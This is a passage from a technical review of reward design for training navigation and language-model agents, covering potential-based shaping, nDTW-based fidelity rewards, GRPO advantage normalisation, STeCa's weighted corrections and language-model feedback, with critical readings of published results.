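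### Guidance or objective

The gains look like a well-known device for speeding up learning without changing what the agent should learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a task that already has a reward and add a bonus for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Policies that were best without the bonus provably remain best with it, and no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment.

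A carelessly designed bonus can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent received a bonus for progress towards the goal and learned to ride in circles to collect it. With a potential-based bonus, riding away loses what riding closer gained, so a full circle earns nothing.

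With no discounting, the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero when an attempt ends, so the total is $-\Phi(s_1)$ however the agent behaves. The nDTW gains use the score so far as the potential, with the path travelled as part of the state, but they never reset it to zero, so the final score stays in the total. The copy on the four-point route therefore earns 0.86, while the side-stepper earns 0.58.

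This deliberately changes which policy is best. If a shortcut and the instructed route both reach the goal, an outcome reward is the same for both, and a proper potential would leave them tied. Keeping the final score gives the instructed route a higher reward. A designer who only wants the agent to find the goal sooner can cancel the score by subtracting $s_m$ at the end. In basic GRPO, this version has no effect because it adds the same constant to every attempt in the group.

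### The first training runs

Ilharco and colleagues compared the nDTW gains with a goal-oriented reward, which rewards the agent for each metre it gets closer to the goal and adds 1 for success or subtracts 1 for failure, whatever its route. The fidelity-oriented agent received the nDTW gains and, if it succeeded, a bonus of $1 - d/d_{th}$, where $d$ is its final distance from the goal. This bonus is 1 if the agent stops exactly at the goal and shrinks to zero at the threshold $d_{th}$ of 3 metres.

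The table gives their results in unseen buildings, as percentages.

| Measure | R2R, random | R2R, goal | R2R, fidelity | R4R, random | R4R, goal | R4R, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5.1 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| SPL | 3.3 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 2.2 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| SED | 5.8 | 31.9 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| CLS | 29.0 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| nDTW | 27.9 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 18.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 |
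| SDTW | 3.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |

On R4R, the fidelity reward improved the route but not the success rate. Dividing SDTW by the success rate gives the average nDTW among successful attempts, which rose modestly, from about 0.40 to 0.44. Even the agent trained with the fidelity reward was still far from the reference path on a typical success.

The nDTW score rose by 3.9 points on R2R, slightly more than on R4R. This is surprising because R2R's references are shortest paths, which a goal-oriented agent should learn anyway. Some of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to winding routes. The two reward functions also score success differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding nDTW gains.

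The biggest improvement on R4R is in SPL, which is also the most misleading measure of fidelity. SPL divided by the success rate gives the average ratio of the shortest path to the path travelled, counting only successes. This ratio rose from 0.52 to 0.75, so the fidelity-oriented agent took shorter routes when it succeeded. A perfect copy of a typical R4R reference, 20 metres long with a goal 10 metres away, would have a ratio of only about 0.5. Ilharco and colleagues also don't count the SPL gain as evidence of fidelity, but they attribute it to the agent's paths becoming closer in length to the references, which is hard to reconcile with these ratios.

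SED, the success-weighted edit distance, hardly separates the two trained agents on R4R, which score 9.6 and 9.4. Ilharco and colleagues add that it ranks random paths above both. But the random walker's SED is higher than its success rate on both datasets, which SED's definition rules out, so those two figures must contain an error. The small gap between the trained agents is better evidence against SED.

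Landi, Baraldi and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Attention Networks for Low-Level Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used almost the same reward for an agent that turns in steps of 30 degrees instead of jumping between viewpoints. They first trained it to copy demonstrations, then switched to REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method. In unseen buildings on R2R, the second stage raised nDTW from 0.36 to 0.41 and SDTW from 0.25 to 0.28, while success stayed at 40%. They did not train a second agent with a goal-oriented reward for comparison, so these gains can be attributed only to the second stage as a whole. The result fits the pattern on R4R, where the agent followed the route more closely but reached the goal no more often.

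The update Landi and colleagues give weights each action by its own gain plus the reward for success, but leaves out later gains. In a failed attempt, the side-stepper's return to the route would therefore have a weight of −0.02, so training would slightly discourage it. A method that counts later rewards avoids this problem.

Turning on the spot can also distort the score if the simulator records a position after every action, because each turn records the same position again. These repeats add nothing to the DTW distance when the agent is on the route, but each one increases it when the agent is off the route. Suppose the side-stepper needs six turns of 30 degrees at (4,4) to face the way it came. It is then recorded there seven times, so the DTW distance rises from 4 to 28 and the nDTW score falls from 0.72 to 0.10. This may partly explain why Landi and colleagues' agent had a much higher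 nDTW score, 0.53, when they retrained it to jump between viewpoints, although its CLS barely changed. Deleting consecutive repeats of a position before computing DTW solves the problem.

### Adding success and multiplying by it

SDTW multiplies the nDTW score by success, so every failed episode gets a reward of zero. Adding a separate reward for success to the nDTW score instead still gives failed episodes different rewards depending on how closely they follow the reference path.

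Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ETP-R1*, do both. Their agent navigates in continuous space by choosing waypoints, which a simple controller then walks to. One of their two benchmarks is RxR-CE, whose instructions average 120 words and whose routes, about 15 metres long, are often not the shortest. There the reward for an attempt is

$$\mathrm{nDTW} + \mathrm{SDTW} + \mathrm{gSPL} - \frac{d_{\text{final}}}{6},$$

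where $d_{\text{final}}$ is the final distance from the goal in metres. The third term is SPL with the length of the reference in place of the shortest path. This removes ordinary SPL's incentive to take short cuts, but it doesn't penalise them either, because any successful path no longer than the reference gets the full score. Only the two DTW terms do that.

The next table compares the rewards on the four-point route.

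| Attempt | nDTW score | SDTW | Gains plus success term (Ilharco and colleagues) | Four-part sum (Ye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Side-step to (4,4) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 2.03 |
| Stops at (8,0) | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Never moves | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.86 |

Both combined rewards rank the attempts sensibly and distinguish between the two failures. The four-part sum also rewards success more when the agent followed the route, because crossing the success threshold adds the nDTW score and gSPL to the total. If these are 0.7 and 0.8, crossing it adds 1.5, as much as a 9-metre difference in final distance.

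Ye and colleagues pretrained their model, trained it further with DAgger on 90% of the task data, and used the other 10% for GRPO with groups of eight attempts. On RxR-CE routes in unseen buildings, the GRPO stage had these effects:

| | Success | nDTW | SDTW | Final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DAgger | 58.3% | 63.8 | 48.5 | 5.42 m |
| After GRPO | 59.9% | 65.3 | 50.4 | 5.22 m |

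All the scores improved, but mostly because the agent reached the goal more often. The average nDTW score rose from about 0.83 to 0.84 among successful attempts, and from about 0.37 to no more than 0.38 among failures. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, the agent followed the route more closely but didn't succeed more often. The later agent had much less room to improve its route-following, since it already followed the route closely when it succeeded. Ye and colleagues did not train a version without the DTW terms, and the GRPO stage used tasks that the DAgger stage had not, so we can't attribute the gain to the nDTW score.

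Ye and colleagues' tests of the training settings are more informative, although they come from R2R-CE, the continuous version of R2R, where the reward contains no DTW term. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, makes the attempts in a group more varied. Turning it off during the attempts lowered success from 65.4% to 63.8%. Flattening the action probabilities to create variety instead lowered it to 63.5%, close to the 63% from before GRPO. Settings unrelated to the reward can therefore determine whether GRPO helps.

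### Setting the weights

The four-part sum gives the final distance a weight of 1/6 and every other term a weight of 1. These weights are hard to interpret on their own because GRPO learns from differences within a group. If every attempt in a group succeeds, SDTW equals nDTW, so fidelity counts twice. If only some succeed, the jump in reward at the success threshold usually outweighs all other differences.

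Reward terms with equal weights can have very different effects on the total. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a navigation planner whose GRPO reward has three equally weighted terms. One penalises the average distance between each planned point and the corresponding reference point. Another is the sum of the logarithms of five probabilities from a model that checks the planner's output for consistency, and it has no lower limit. If all five probabilities are 0.9, this term is about −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.01, it falls to about −5.0, which lowers the reward as much as adding 4.5 units to the average distance from the reference.

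A designer can find such imbalances before training by sampling a few dozen groups from the starting policy and measuring how much each term varies within a group. A term that hardly varies has little influence, even if its weight is large.

### Comparing short stretches

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GN0*, don't score a whole route. Their model looks at the current view and recent history, then predicts the next six actions, each a 15-degree turn, a step of 0.25 metres, or a stop. The reward is

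$$R_{\text{traj}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{first}} - \lambda_2 R_{\text{col}} - \lambda_3 R_{\text{len}} - \lambda_4 R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

The main term, $R_{\text{traj}}$, measures how closely the positions and headings produced by the predicted actions match those produced by the reference actions from the same starting place. The other terms reward a correct first action and penalise collisions, a wrong number of actions, and output in the wrong format.

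Ranking predictions by where their actions lead can reverse the order given by counting matching actions. In the earlier example of a left turn made one action late, two of the six actions are wrong, but the agent ends up about 6 centimetres from the reference endpoint, with the same heading. If the reference instead turns right and goes forward five times, a prediction that turns left and then goes forward five times has only one wrong action, but it ends up 65 centimetres away, facing 30 degrees off.

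Li, Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on copying alone. Their model can also write its route as coordinates, with a separate token for each of 1,000 values. A copying loss treats a coordinate that is one unit off like any other wrong token, even if the point is almost in the right place.

Short stretches also work better for rewarding an agent that recovers after straying. The researchers collected the references by letting the agent move around the simulator, much as in their DAgger stage, where a planner worked out the best route from wherever the agent was. When the agent strays, the reference therefore shows the way back. A fixed reference for the whole route would keep penalizing the agent for the detour.

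The researchers trained the agent with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using eight predictions per situation. They tested the contribution of whole stages, not of single reward terms. In familiar buildings, using only the robot's own camera, the agent succeeded in 41.9% of attempts without the DAPO stage and 46.9% with it.

In unseen buildings the reported gain from DAPO is larger, from 28.1% to 38.9%, but the rows for the agents without DAPO and without DAgger may be swapped. In the table, the agent that skipped DAgger and went straight to DAPO scores 37.8%, and the one that skipped both stages scores 29.4%. Yet according to the text, DAPO without DAgger brought no meaningful improvement. The path lengths also look swapped. In familiar buildings the agent without DAPO travelled 5.0 metres on average and the one without DAgger 3.0, while in unseen buildings the figures are 3.1 and 4.9. If the rows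 were swapped, DAPO added only about 1 point in unseen buildings. The 5-point gain in familiar buildings is more reliable.

### When every attempt is good

Ye and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation, as basic GRPO does, and so do Li, Zhang and colleagues. With a fidelity reward, this becomes a problem once the agent is good. Suppose four attempts all succeed, with nDTW scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.925 and their standard deviation is about 0.018, so the advantages are about +1.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −1.4.

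With a threshold of 3 metres, the best and worst of these attempts differ by only 16 centimetres of DTW distance per reference point. The worst is still a success that users would accept, but training lowers the probability of its actions almost as strongly as it would for a failure. If the fourth attempt had failed and scored 0 under SDTW, its advantage would have been −1.7.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds are common with strong agents. When Dai and colleagues ran GPT-6-Astra six times on each of 100 tasks, across two reasoning settings, it succeeded every time on 62 of them, and its successful paths usually stayed close to the reference. A group of eight successes has no effect on training with a pure outcome reward, but with a fidelity reward, small differences in the path produce a full-sized update.

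One remedy is to skip the division. Another is to add a constant, such as 0.1, to the standard deviation before dividing. The table shows the advantages in each case.

| Scores in the group | Divided by standard deviation | Not divided | Divided by standard deviation + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 | 1.39, 0.28, −0.28, −1.39 | 0.025, 0.005, −0.005, −0.025 | 0.21, 0.04, −0.04, −0.21 |
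| 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0 | 0.62, 0.57, 0.54, −1.73 | 0.25, 0.23, 0.22, −0.70 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.44, −1.39 |

Without the division, the failure has 28 times the weight of the slightly untidy success. The drawback is that the scale of the reward now matters, so a designer must be careful with units and the exponential in the nDTW score.

Li, Wan and colleagues skipped the division because it amplifies noise in groups with little variety. Their agent succeeded in 79.4% of R2R attempts after learning to copy demonstrations. Further training with standard GRPO raised this to 80.2%, while using Dr. GRPO instead, a version that drops the division, raised it to 81.9%. Dr. GRPO also stops adjusting for the length of an attempt, so dropping the division may not account for the whole difference. Their reward contained no distance to a reference. Adding one should make the noise problem worse, because attempts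 almost never tie on a fidelity score.

A designer can also build a tolerance $\tau$ into the score itself:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\max\left(0,\; \mathrm{DTW}/|R| - \tau\right)}{d_{th}}\right).$$

With a tolerance of 0.35 metres, all four successful attempts score 1 and have no effect on training. But if one drifts a centimetre beyond the tolerance, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of −1.7. A tolerance therefore works best with one of the other two remedies.

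None of these remedies depends on why an attempt left the route. Two attempts that each lost 0.05 still get the same advantage, even if one wobbled down an empty corridor and the other went back to check a room number.

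## Weighting corrections and detours with language-model feedback

A language model can judge whether a step in a trajectory made sense, which a distance cannot do. STeCa, Wang and colleagues' training method, uses both a language model and a distance, but in its standard version the language model only explains the corrections.

### Finding a mistake and writing the correction

The agent is Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small language model from 2023. It first learns to copy expert trajectories, 2,851 from ALFWorld and 4,920 from VirtualHome. The agent writes a short thought before each action. The original trajectories contain only actions, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, add plausible thoughts.

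The next stage estimates how promising each step is. From a given point in a trajectory, the agent plays the task to the end five times, choosing its actions at random according to their probabilities. The value of that point is the share of the five continuations that complete the task. At each step along an expert trajectory, the agent also proposes an action of its own. STeCa flags this action $\hat a_t$ as deviated if

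$$v(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, \hat a_t) - v(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) < \delta,$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the expert's actions so far, $v$ is the estimated value and $\delta$ is a threshold, which the researchers set to 0. An action is therefore a mistake if the agent's estimated chance of success drops after it.

In the eight-action plan for putting a clean mug on a shelf, the agent is holding the dirty mug after the expert's first four actions. Suppose three of five continuations from there succeed, for a value of 0.6. If the agent then chooses its own next action and goes straight to the shelf, only one of five continuations succeeds, so the value falls to 0.2 and STeCa flags the action.

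The main advantage of this test is that it depends on outcomes rather than closeness to the expert. An agent that skips the empty drawer departs from the expert, but this shouldn't lower its chance of finishing. However, the test measures the current agent's chance of finishing, so a sound route that this agent can't yet complete will look like a mistake.

Estimates from five samples are also noisy. If an action leaves the true chance of success at 50%, the rule still flags it 38% of the time, because the two estimates differ by luck. If an action lowers the chance from 80% to 50%, the rule misses it 24% of the time. With $\delta = 0$, any drop counts, however small, so using 50 continuations would raise the false alarm rate for the harmless action to 46%. A designer therefore needs both more samples and a negative $\delta$, so that the rule ignores small drops.

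Wang and colleagues varied the threshold $\delta$, but their experiment could not test its effect. With five samples, every value is a multiple of 0.2, so thresholds of −0.01 and 0 flag the same actions, and so do 0.05 and 0.1. The success rates in unseen ALFWorld tasks were 75.8% and 76.1% for the first pair and 75.5% and 75.2% for the second. The 0.3-point difference within each pair can only be noise, and it is as large as the difference between 75.8% and 75.5%. Under the researchers' formula, a higher threshold flags more actions, which contradicts their suggestion that it filters out too many opportunities for correction.

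Once STeCa has flagged an action, it gives GPT-4o the history up to and including that action, the expert's action, and a statement that the last step was not optimal. GPT-4o then writes a thought that would lead the agent to notice the problem and take the expert's action. For the mug, the thought might be that it is still dirty and has to go to the sink first. A corrected trajectory consists of this thought, the expert's action and the rest of the expert's trajectory. GPT-4o doesn't choose the correction or, in the standard version, judge whether the agent made a mistake.

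The construction is weak because the expert's action was right for the situation before the mistake and may not work after it. Suppose the expert takes the mug from the counter, but the agent walks to the sink without it. The agent now has to walk back before it can take the mug. Wang and colleagues don't describe running the corrected trajectories to check whether they succeed.

Their printed example has a similar problem. An agent looking for two pans overlooks one in cabinet 2 and goes on to cabinet 3. The STeCa agent then identifies the error and takes the pan from cabinet 2, apparently while still at cabinet 3. The example is also a poor comparison because the two rival agents find a plate in cabinet 3, whereas the STeCa agent later finds a pot and the second pan there.

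### What the weights do

The final stage trains the agent on three datasets. The first contains the corrected trajectories. The second comes from failed attempts and contains the expert's actions from the first error onwards. The third contains attempts in which the agent succeeded by itself, often after trial and error, together with the expert's trajectories for the same tasks.

Each trajectory's reward depends on $d$, an nDTW distance for which lower means closer. For a correction, $d$ is the distance between the corrected trajectory and the one that went wrong. For an expert continuation, it is the distance between the expert's remaining actions and the agent's, and for a successful attempt, between the whole attempt and the expert's. The table gives the rewards when $d = 0.4$. The coefficient $\eta$ sets how much the distance affects the reward, and the researchers used 1 for VirtualHome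 and 0.01 for ALFWorld.

| What the agent imitates | Reward | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after a deviated action | $1 + \eta d$ | 1.4 | 1.004 |
| Expert continuation after a failure | $1 + \eta d$ | 1.4 | 1.004 |
| Its own successful but roundabout attempt | $1 - \eta d$ | 0.6 | 0.996 |

The plus signs could suggest that STeCa pays the agent for straying from the expert. It doesn't, as the training objective shows:

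$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{corrections}}[r_c \log \pi_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}[r_s \log \pi_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}[r_e \log \pi_\theta].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the agent gives to the trajectory it should imitate, and $r_c$, $r_s$ and $r_e$ are the rewards from the table, in the same order. With a plus sign, the trajectory to imitate is the expert's or leads back to it. The attempt that went wrong affects only the size of the weight. A larger mistake therefore makes the agent imitate the correction more strongly, but the agent gains nothing by making larger mistakes because it isn't collecting these rewards on new attempts. Elkoussy and Perez instead reward closeness directly on new attempts.

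The minus sign also has less effect than it appears to, because STeCa, unlike GRPO, doesn't subtract an average. A weight of 0.6 is still positive, so training makes the roundabout attempt more probable, though by less than a weight of 1 would. Suppose the agent trains on one expert trajectory with weight 1 and one roundabout success with weight 0.6, and the two diverge at some step. A policy that fits both perfectly takes the expert's action there with probability 1/1.6, or 62.5%. With $\eta = 0.01$, the probability is 50.1%, almost the same as the 50% it would be without weights.

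The four departures from the mug plan show which departures the formula can distinguish. The next table uses an element cost of 0 for identical actions and 1 for different ones.

| Departure | What the agent imitates | $d$ | Weight, $\eta = 1$ | Weight, $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the cleaning | Expert's actions from the sink onwards | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.004 |
| Picks up a bowl, puts it back | Its own attempt | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
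| Opens and closes a second drawer | Its own attempt | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
| Leaves the empty drawer alone | Its own attempt | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

Like an outcome reward, STeCa separates the mistake from the successes, but it gives the recovery and the pointless detour the same weight. It gives the better route the lowest weight because that route has the same total DTW distance in fewer steps. GPT-4o could probably distinguish these cases, but STeCa never gives it the successful attempts.

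Wang and colleagues don't specify the element cost they used. They mention L2 and cosine distance as examples, but both need vectors, and they don't explain how a text command becomes one. The README in their code repository lists the scripts for building the data and training the agent, but gives neither the element cost nor $\eta$. Anyone reusing the weights would need to know the element cost, because embeddings and exact matching can give very different values of $d$ for the same commands. Wang and colleagues also treat each thought and its action as a single item, and if the element cost does the same, part of $d$ reflects how the agent phrased its reasoning.

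### Where the improvement comes from

The main competing method is IPR, introduced in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024). Like STeCa, IPR estimates the value of individual steps, but it uses the estimates to build pairs of better and worse continuations and trains the agent to prefer the better ones. The table gives success rates for IPR, STeCa and several variants of STeCa. The DPO variant trains on pairs as IPR does, but uses STeCa's data.

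| Training | VirtualHome, familiar | VirtualHome, unseen | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 64.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| IPR | 67.6 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| STeCa, agent writes its own reflections | 66.0 | 61.1 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 68.0 |
| STeCa, trained model scores the steps | 68.2 | 61.8 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| STeCa without reinforced training | 68.8 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 74.9 | 69.6 |
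| STeCa with DPO | 66.8 | 63.5 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| STeCa, GPT-4o scores the steps | 69.1 | 62.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 70.2 |
| STeCa | 69.6 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 70.9 |

(The paper prints an average of 63.3 for copying, but the four scores give 62.5.)

STeCa's lead over IPR is 2.3 points, or about 18 of the 768 test tasks. Two equally good agents could easily differ by that much if their successes were independent. But STeCa also scored higher than IPR with two other base models on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments. STeCa did not score lower than IPR in any of the ten comparisons, so it probably does have a small advantage.

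STeCa's advantage may be larger on long tasks. In unseen VirtualHome tasks of more than 13 steps, STeCa succeeded in 48.9%, IPR in 42.2% and the copying agent in 40.0%. On tasks of up to seven steps, STeCa only matched the copying agent. The percentages for long tasks fit 22, 19 and 18 successes out of 45, so STeCa's lead over IPR there seems to be three tasks.

These figures compare training methods on an old, small model, so they don't show how well current agents do on ALFWorld. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists average success rates of up to 98.7% for ALFWorld.

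Weighting by distance accounts for at most 1.3 points of STeCa's 8.4-point gain over copying the expert. Copying the expert scores 62.5 and the full method scores 70.9, but a variant without reinforced training, which simply copies the best trajectories that STeCa collected, already reaches 69.6. Even the remaining 1.3 points may not all come from the weights, because the variant also drops the roundabout successes.

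The two benchmarks use very different values of $\eta$, which allows a further check. On ALFWorld, $\eta = 0.01$ and distances lie between 0 and 1, so every reward is within 1% of 1 and the weights are practically equal. Reinforced training still added 2.2 and 1.2 points there, compared with 0.8 and 1.2 on VirtualHome. The last 1.3 points therefore most likely come from the additional data, since a gain caused by the distance should appear mainly on VirtualHome.

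A neural network seems unlikely to pick up a difference of less than 1% between weights when the reinforced training makes only one pass through the data. In principle, though, even a tiny advantage for the expert's action might change a choice, because the tests always take the most probable action.

Wang and colleagues do not report the experiment that would settle this, a run with $\eta = 0$, which would keep all the data and set every weight to 1. They also report no runs with other values of $\eta$. A designer who tries STeCa should start with the $\eta = 0$ run. Another useful control is to shuffle the distances among the trajectories, which keeps the spread of the weights but breaks their link to the size of the mistake.

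Removing whole sets of data had clearer effects. On unseen tasks, training without the agent's own successes lowered the success rate by 3.1 points on VirtualHome and 4.9 on ALFWorld. Removing the expert continuations lowered it by 2.1 and 2.2 points, and removing the corrections by 1.4 and 1.0. The formula therefore reduces the weight of the set whose removal lowered success the most. This suggests that detours are valuable but doesn't prove it, because the same set contains the complete expert trajectories for those tasks, and removing any set leaves less training data.

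The quality of the language model's writing seems to matter more than the weights. When the agent wrote the reflections itself, the average fell by about 3 points. On unseen tasks, this version scored 61.1% and 73.3%, while the version with no corrections scored 62.2% and 75.1%, so bad explanations may be worse than none. Some of GPT-4o's contribution may also come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one, which would help regardless of any theory of recovery.

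GPT-4o scored steps nearly as well as the sampled continuations did, with an average result of 70.2 against 70.9. It receives a prompt containing some examples with their sampled values and returns a score between 0 and 1. This is the only case in which language-model feedback decides which actions count as mistakes. Using GPT-4o also takes much less computation. With sampling, scoring ten expert actions and one alternative to each takes up to 100 continuations, which Wang and colleagues name as the first limitation of their method.

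A language model could also adjust $\eta$. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) does this for other weights in a racing game, where the agent must be fast but stay on the road. After each round of training, the language model receives the agent's results and the earlier weights, and returns new ones. In the early rounds, off-road driving fell from 83.2% to 14.8% and the average speed rose from 121.3 to 135.2 km/h. Every adjustment requires a full round of training and measurements of what the designer wants. For STeCa, success rate and number of steps would be obvious choices.

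### Starting from a mistake

In the most direct test of STeCa, the researchers replayed an expert's trajectory up to some step, added a deviated action, and let the trained agent take over. They used 100 such cases for each combination of benchmark and task set.

| Training | VirtualHome, familiar | VirtualHome, unseen | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 66% | 60% | 62% | 69% |
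| IPR | 73% | 61% | 75% | 71% |
| STeCa | 83% | 70% | 86% | 80% |

STeCa's lead over IPR is far larger here than in the ordinary tests. But for familiar tasks, the researchers drew the cases from STeCa's own correction data, so the agent may have trained on the answers. The unseen cases are a fairer test, and STeCa leads by 9 points on both benchmarks. That is 18 more successes in 200 cases, roughly enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. This is the best evidence that STeCa agents learn to recover, although it doesn't show that the distance helped them.

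Oddly, the copying agent succeeded slightly more often after a "deviated" action than in the ordinary tests, on all four task sets. This is partly because the expert had already done some of the work. But false alarms would also have this effect, since a test case built on a harmless action barely handicaps the agent. Wang and colleagues cite the finding that deviated actions consistently lower the chance of success as support for their method, but they define deviated actions by that drop.

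In STeCa's printed objective, the history before a correction contains only the expert's actions, even though the reflection refers to the mistake. An agent can't learn to react to a mistake that is missing from its history. The formula is probably incomplete, since the agent did recover in tests that presented it with the mistake. A reimplementation of STeCa should include the deviated action in the history but exclude it from the actions the agent learns to imitate.

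### Corrections that the agent carries out

Two methods from 2026 have the agent carry out the correction itself, which avoids expert actions that no longer fit the situation. *ReflectPO* (2026) searches the agent's own attempts for places where a recovery would be useful. These are either points where an attempt branched off from a reference attempt or loops in which the agent kept returning to the same situation. A stronger language model writes a hint, much like STeCa's reflections. The program then restores the environment to the state saved after the chosen action, inserts the hint and lets the agent continue.

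The environment is in the state that the mistake produced, so an impossible correction fails. *ReflectPO* computes credit for each step from the original attempts and the outcomes of these paired recoveries, whereas STeCa would use a distance as the weight. A successful recovery therefore loses no credit for taking a long way back to the route.

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar check to alternative actions. The agent continues from each alternative to the end of the task, and the alternative enters the training data only if the result is correct. The resulting DPO pairs cover only 16% of the steps. The method achieved relative improvements over imitation of 37% on GAIA-Text-103 and 26% on XBench-DeepSearch.

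Both approaches need an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a text game but hard once an agent has sent an email. Where this isn't possible, the designer may have only a stored expert trajectory and a distance measure, and the corrections then need some other check, such as a person reading a sample of them.

### Feedback on single steps

A language model can also judge the agent's steps without a reference trajectory. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) start with an agent trained to imitate demonstrations and let it attempt a range of tasks. A program turns what the agent saw into text, and GPT-4 reads each attempt and lists the productive steps, meaning those that brought the agent closer to finishing. A small model learns to predict these labels. It then picks out the productive steps in the agent's new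 attempts, and the agent learns to imitate only those steps, along with the original demonstrations.

This is equivalent to giving each step a weight of 1 or 0 in the objective above. Unlike STeCa, the method can therefore weight an error and its correction differently. In the mug example, a good judge would reject the step that picks up the bowl but keep the step that puts it back, so the agent would learn to correct the error without learning to make it. A distance for the whole attempt lowers the weight of both steps equally, along with that of the sensible steps around them.

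Judging actions seems easier for a language model than choosing them. With the same amount of GPT-4 output, Zhong and colleagues trained better agents by having GPT-4 label the agent's actions than by having it choose actions for the agent to imitate. The difference was especially large in ScienceWorld, where there are many possible actions. When they used the small model to pick out productive steps in new environments, one round of training on those steps raised task completion by 3.5 to 12.0%. The benchmarks included ALFWorld, but the set-ups differ too much to compare the results with STeCa's.

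The labels can be no more accurate than the language model that assigns them, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show how large a mistake was. A designer could combine the labels with a distance, for instance by using the language model to label whether a departure was a mistake and the distance to weight the correction. The distance would then no longer penalise better routes.

### Preferences between whole attempts

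Asking which of two attempts is better avoids the need for an absolute score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, trains a network $\hat r$ that gives each state a reward, so that the probability of preferring attempt 1 to attempt 0 is

$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t)\right)}.$$

The agent then trains on $\hat r$ as if it were an ordinary reward.

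Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, tried this with a simulated robot arm from Meta-World. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, judged the attempts from lists of coordinates. In the button-pressing task, its choices agreed with the true task reward only 58.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Early in training almost all attempts are bad, and if one moves the arm too far up while another moves it slightly back and to the left, it isn't obvious which is better.

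Tu and colleagues first asked the language model about each pair twice, in both orders, and discarded the pair if the answers disagreed, which raised the agreement to 64.8%. They then had the model write an imagined trajectory that starts in the same state and does better than the preferred attempt, and added it to the data as the winner of a new pair. Agreement rose to 72.3%, but the agent was also producing better attempts by then, so this increase may partly reflect easier questions. Across several Meta-World tasks, they report success rates comparable to or better than those with preferences taken from the true reward.

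An imagined trajectory is like a reference trajectory that nobody had to demonstrate. Measuring distance to it would be risky, however, because it may be physically impossible. That is harmless when the trajectory only serves as the preferred option in a comparison, but ORCA, for example, fails when the reference contains a position the agent can't reach.

Given the judge's weakness, a designer could rely mostly on the distance to a real demonstration early in training and move towards language-model feedback later, although none of these studies tests such a schedule. The distance can rank two hopeless attempts, though not always in a helpful order, and it takes very little compute. Language-model feedback becomes more informative once the agent's attempts differ meaningfully.

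### Prompting for exploration

With preferences, the designer can also change what counts as a good departure by changing the prompt. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared several ways to get a reward from a language model: asking it for a number, for a preference between two observations, or for a program that computes the reward, and measuring the similarity between embeddings of the observation and the goal. Only preferences worked in all four domains, which ranged from web pages to a robot arm, and embedding similarity did worst.

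One domain was NetHack, a dungeon game with long episodes and levels that change every game, where an agent must explore to make progress. Earlier work rewarded progress as judged by a language model and divided the reward by $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent had seen the same observation in that episode, so a second sighting received an eighth of the reward for the first. Such counts are hard to obtain in many environments because observations rarely repeat exactly, as with camera images.

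Klissarov and colleagues replaced the count with an instruction to the language model. They showed it pairs of observation sequences and told it to avoid those with a lot of repetition. The resulting agent performed about as well as one that used the counts. A fixed reference trajectory would be unlikely to work here, because no single expert path fits a dungeon that is different in every game.

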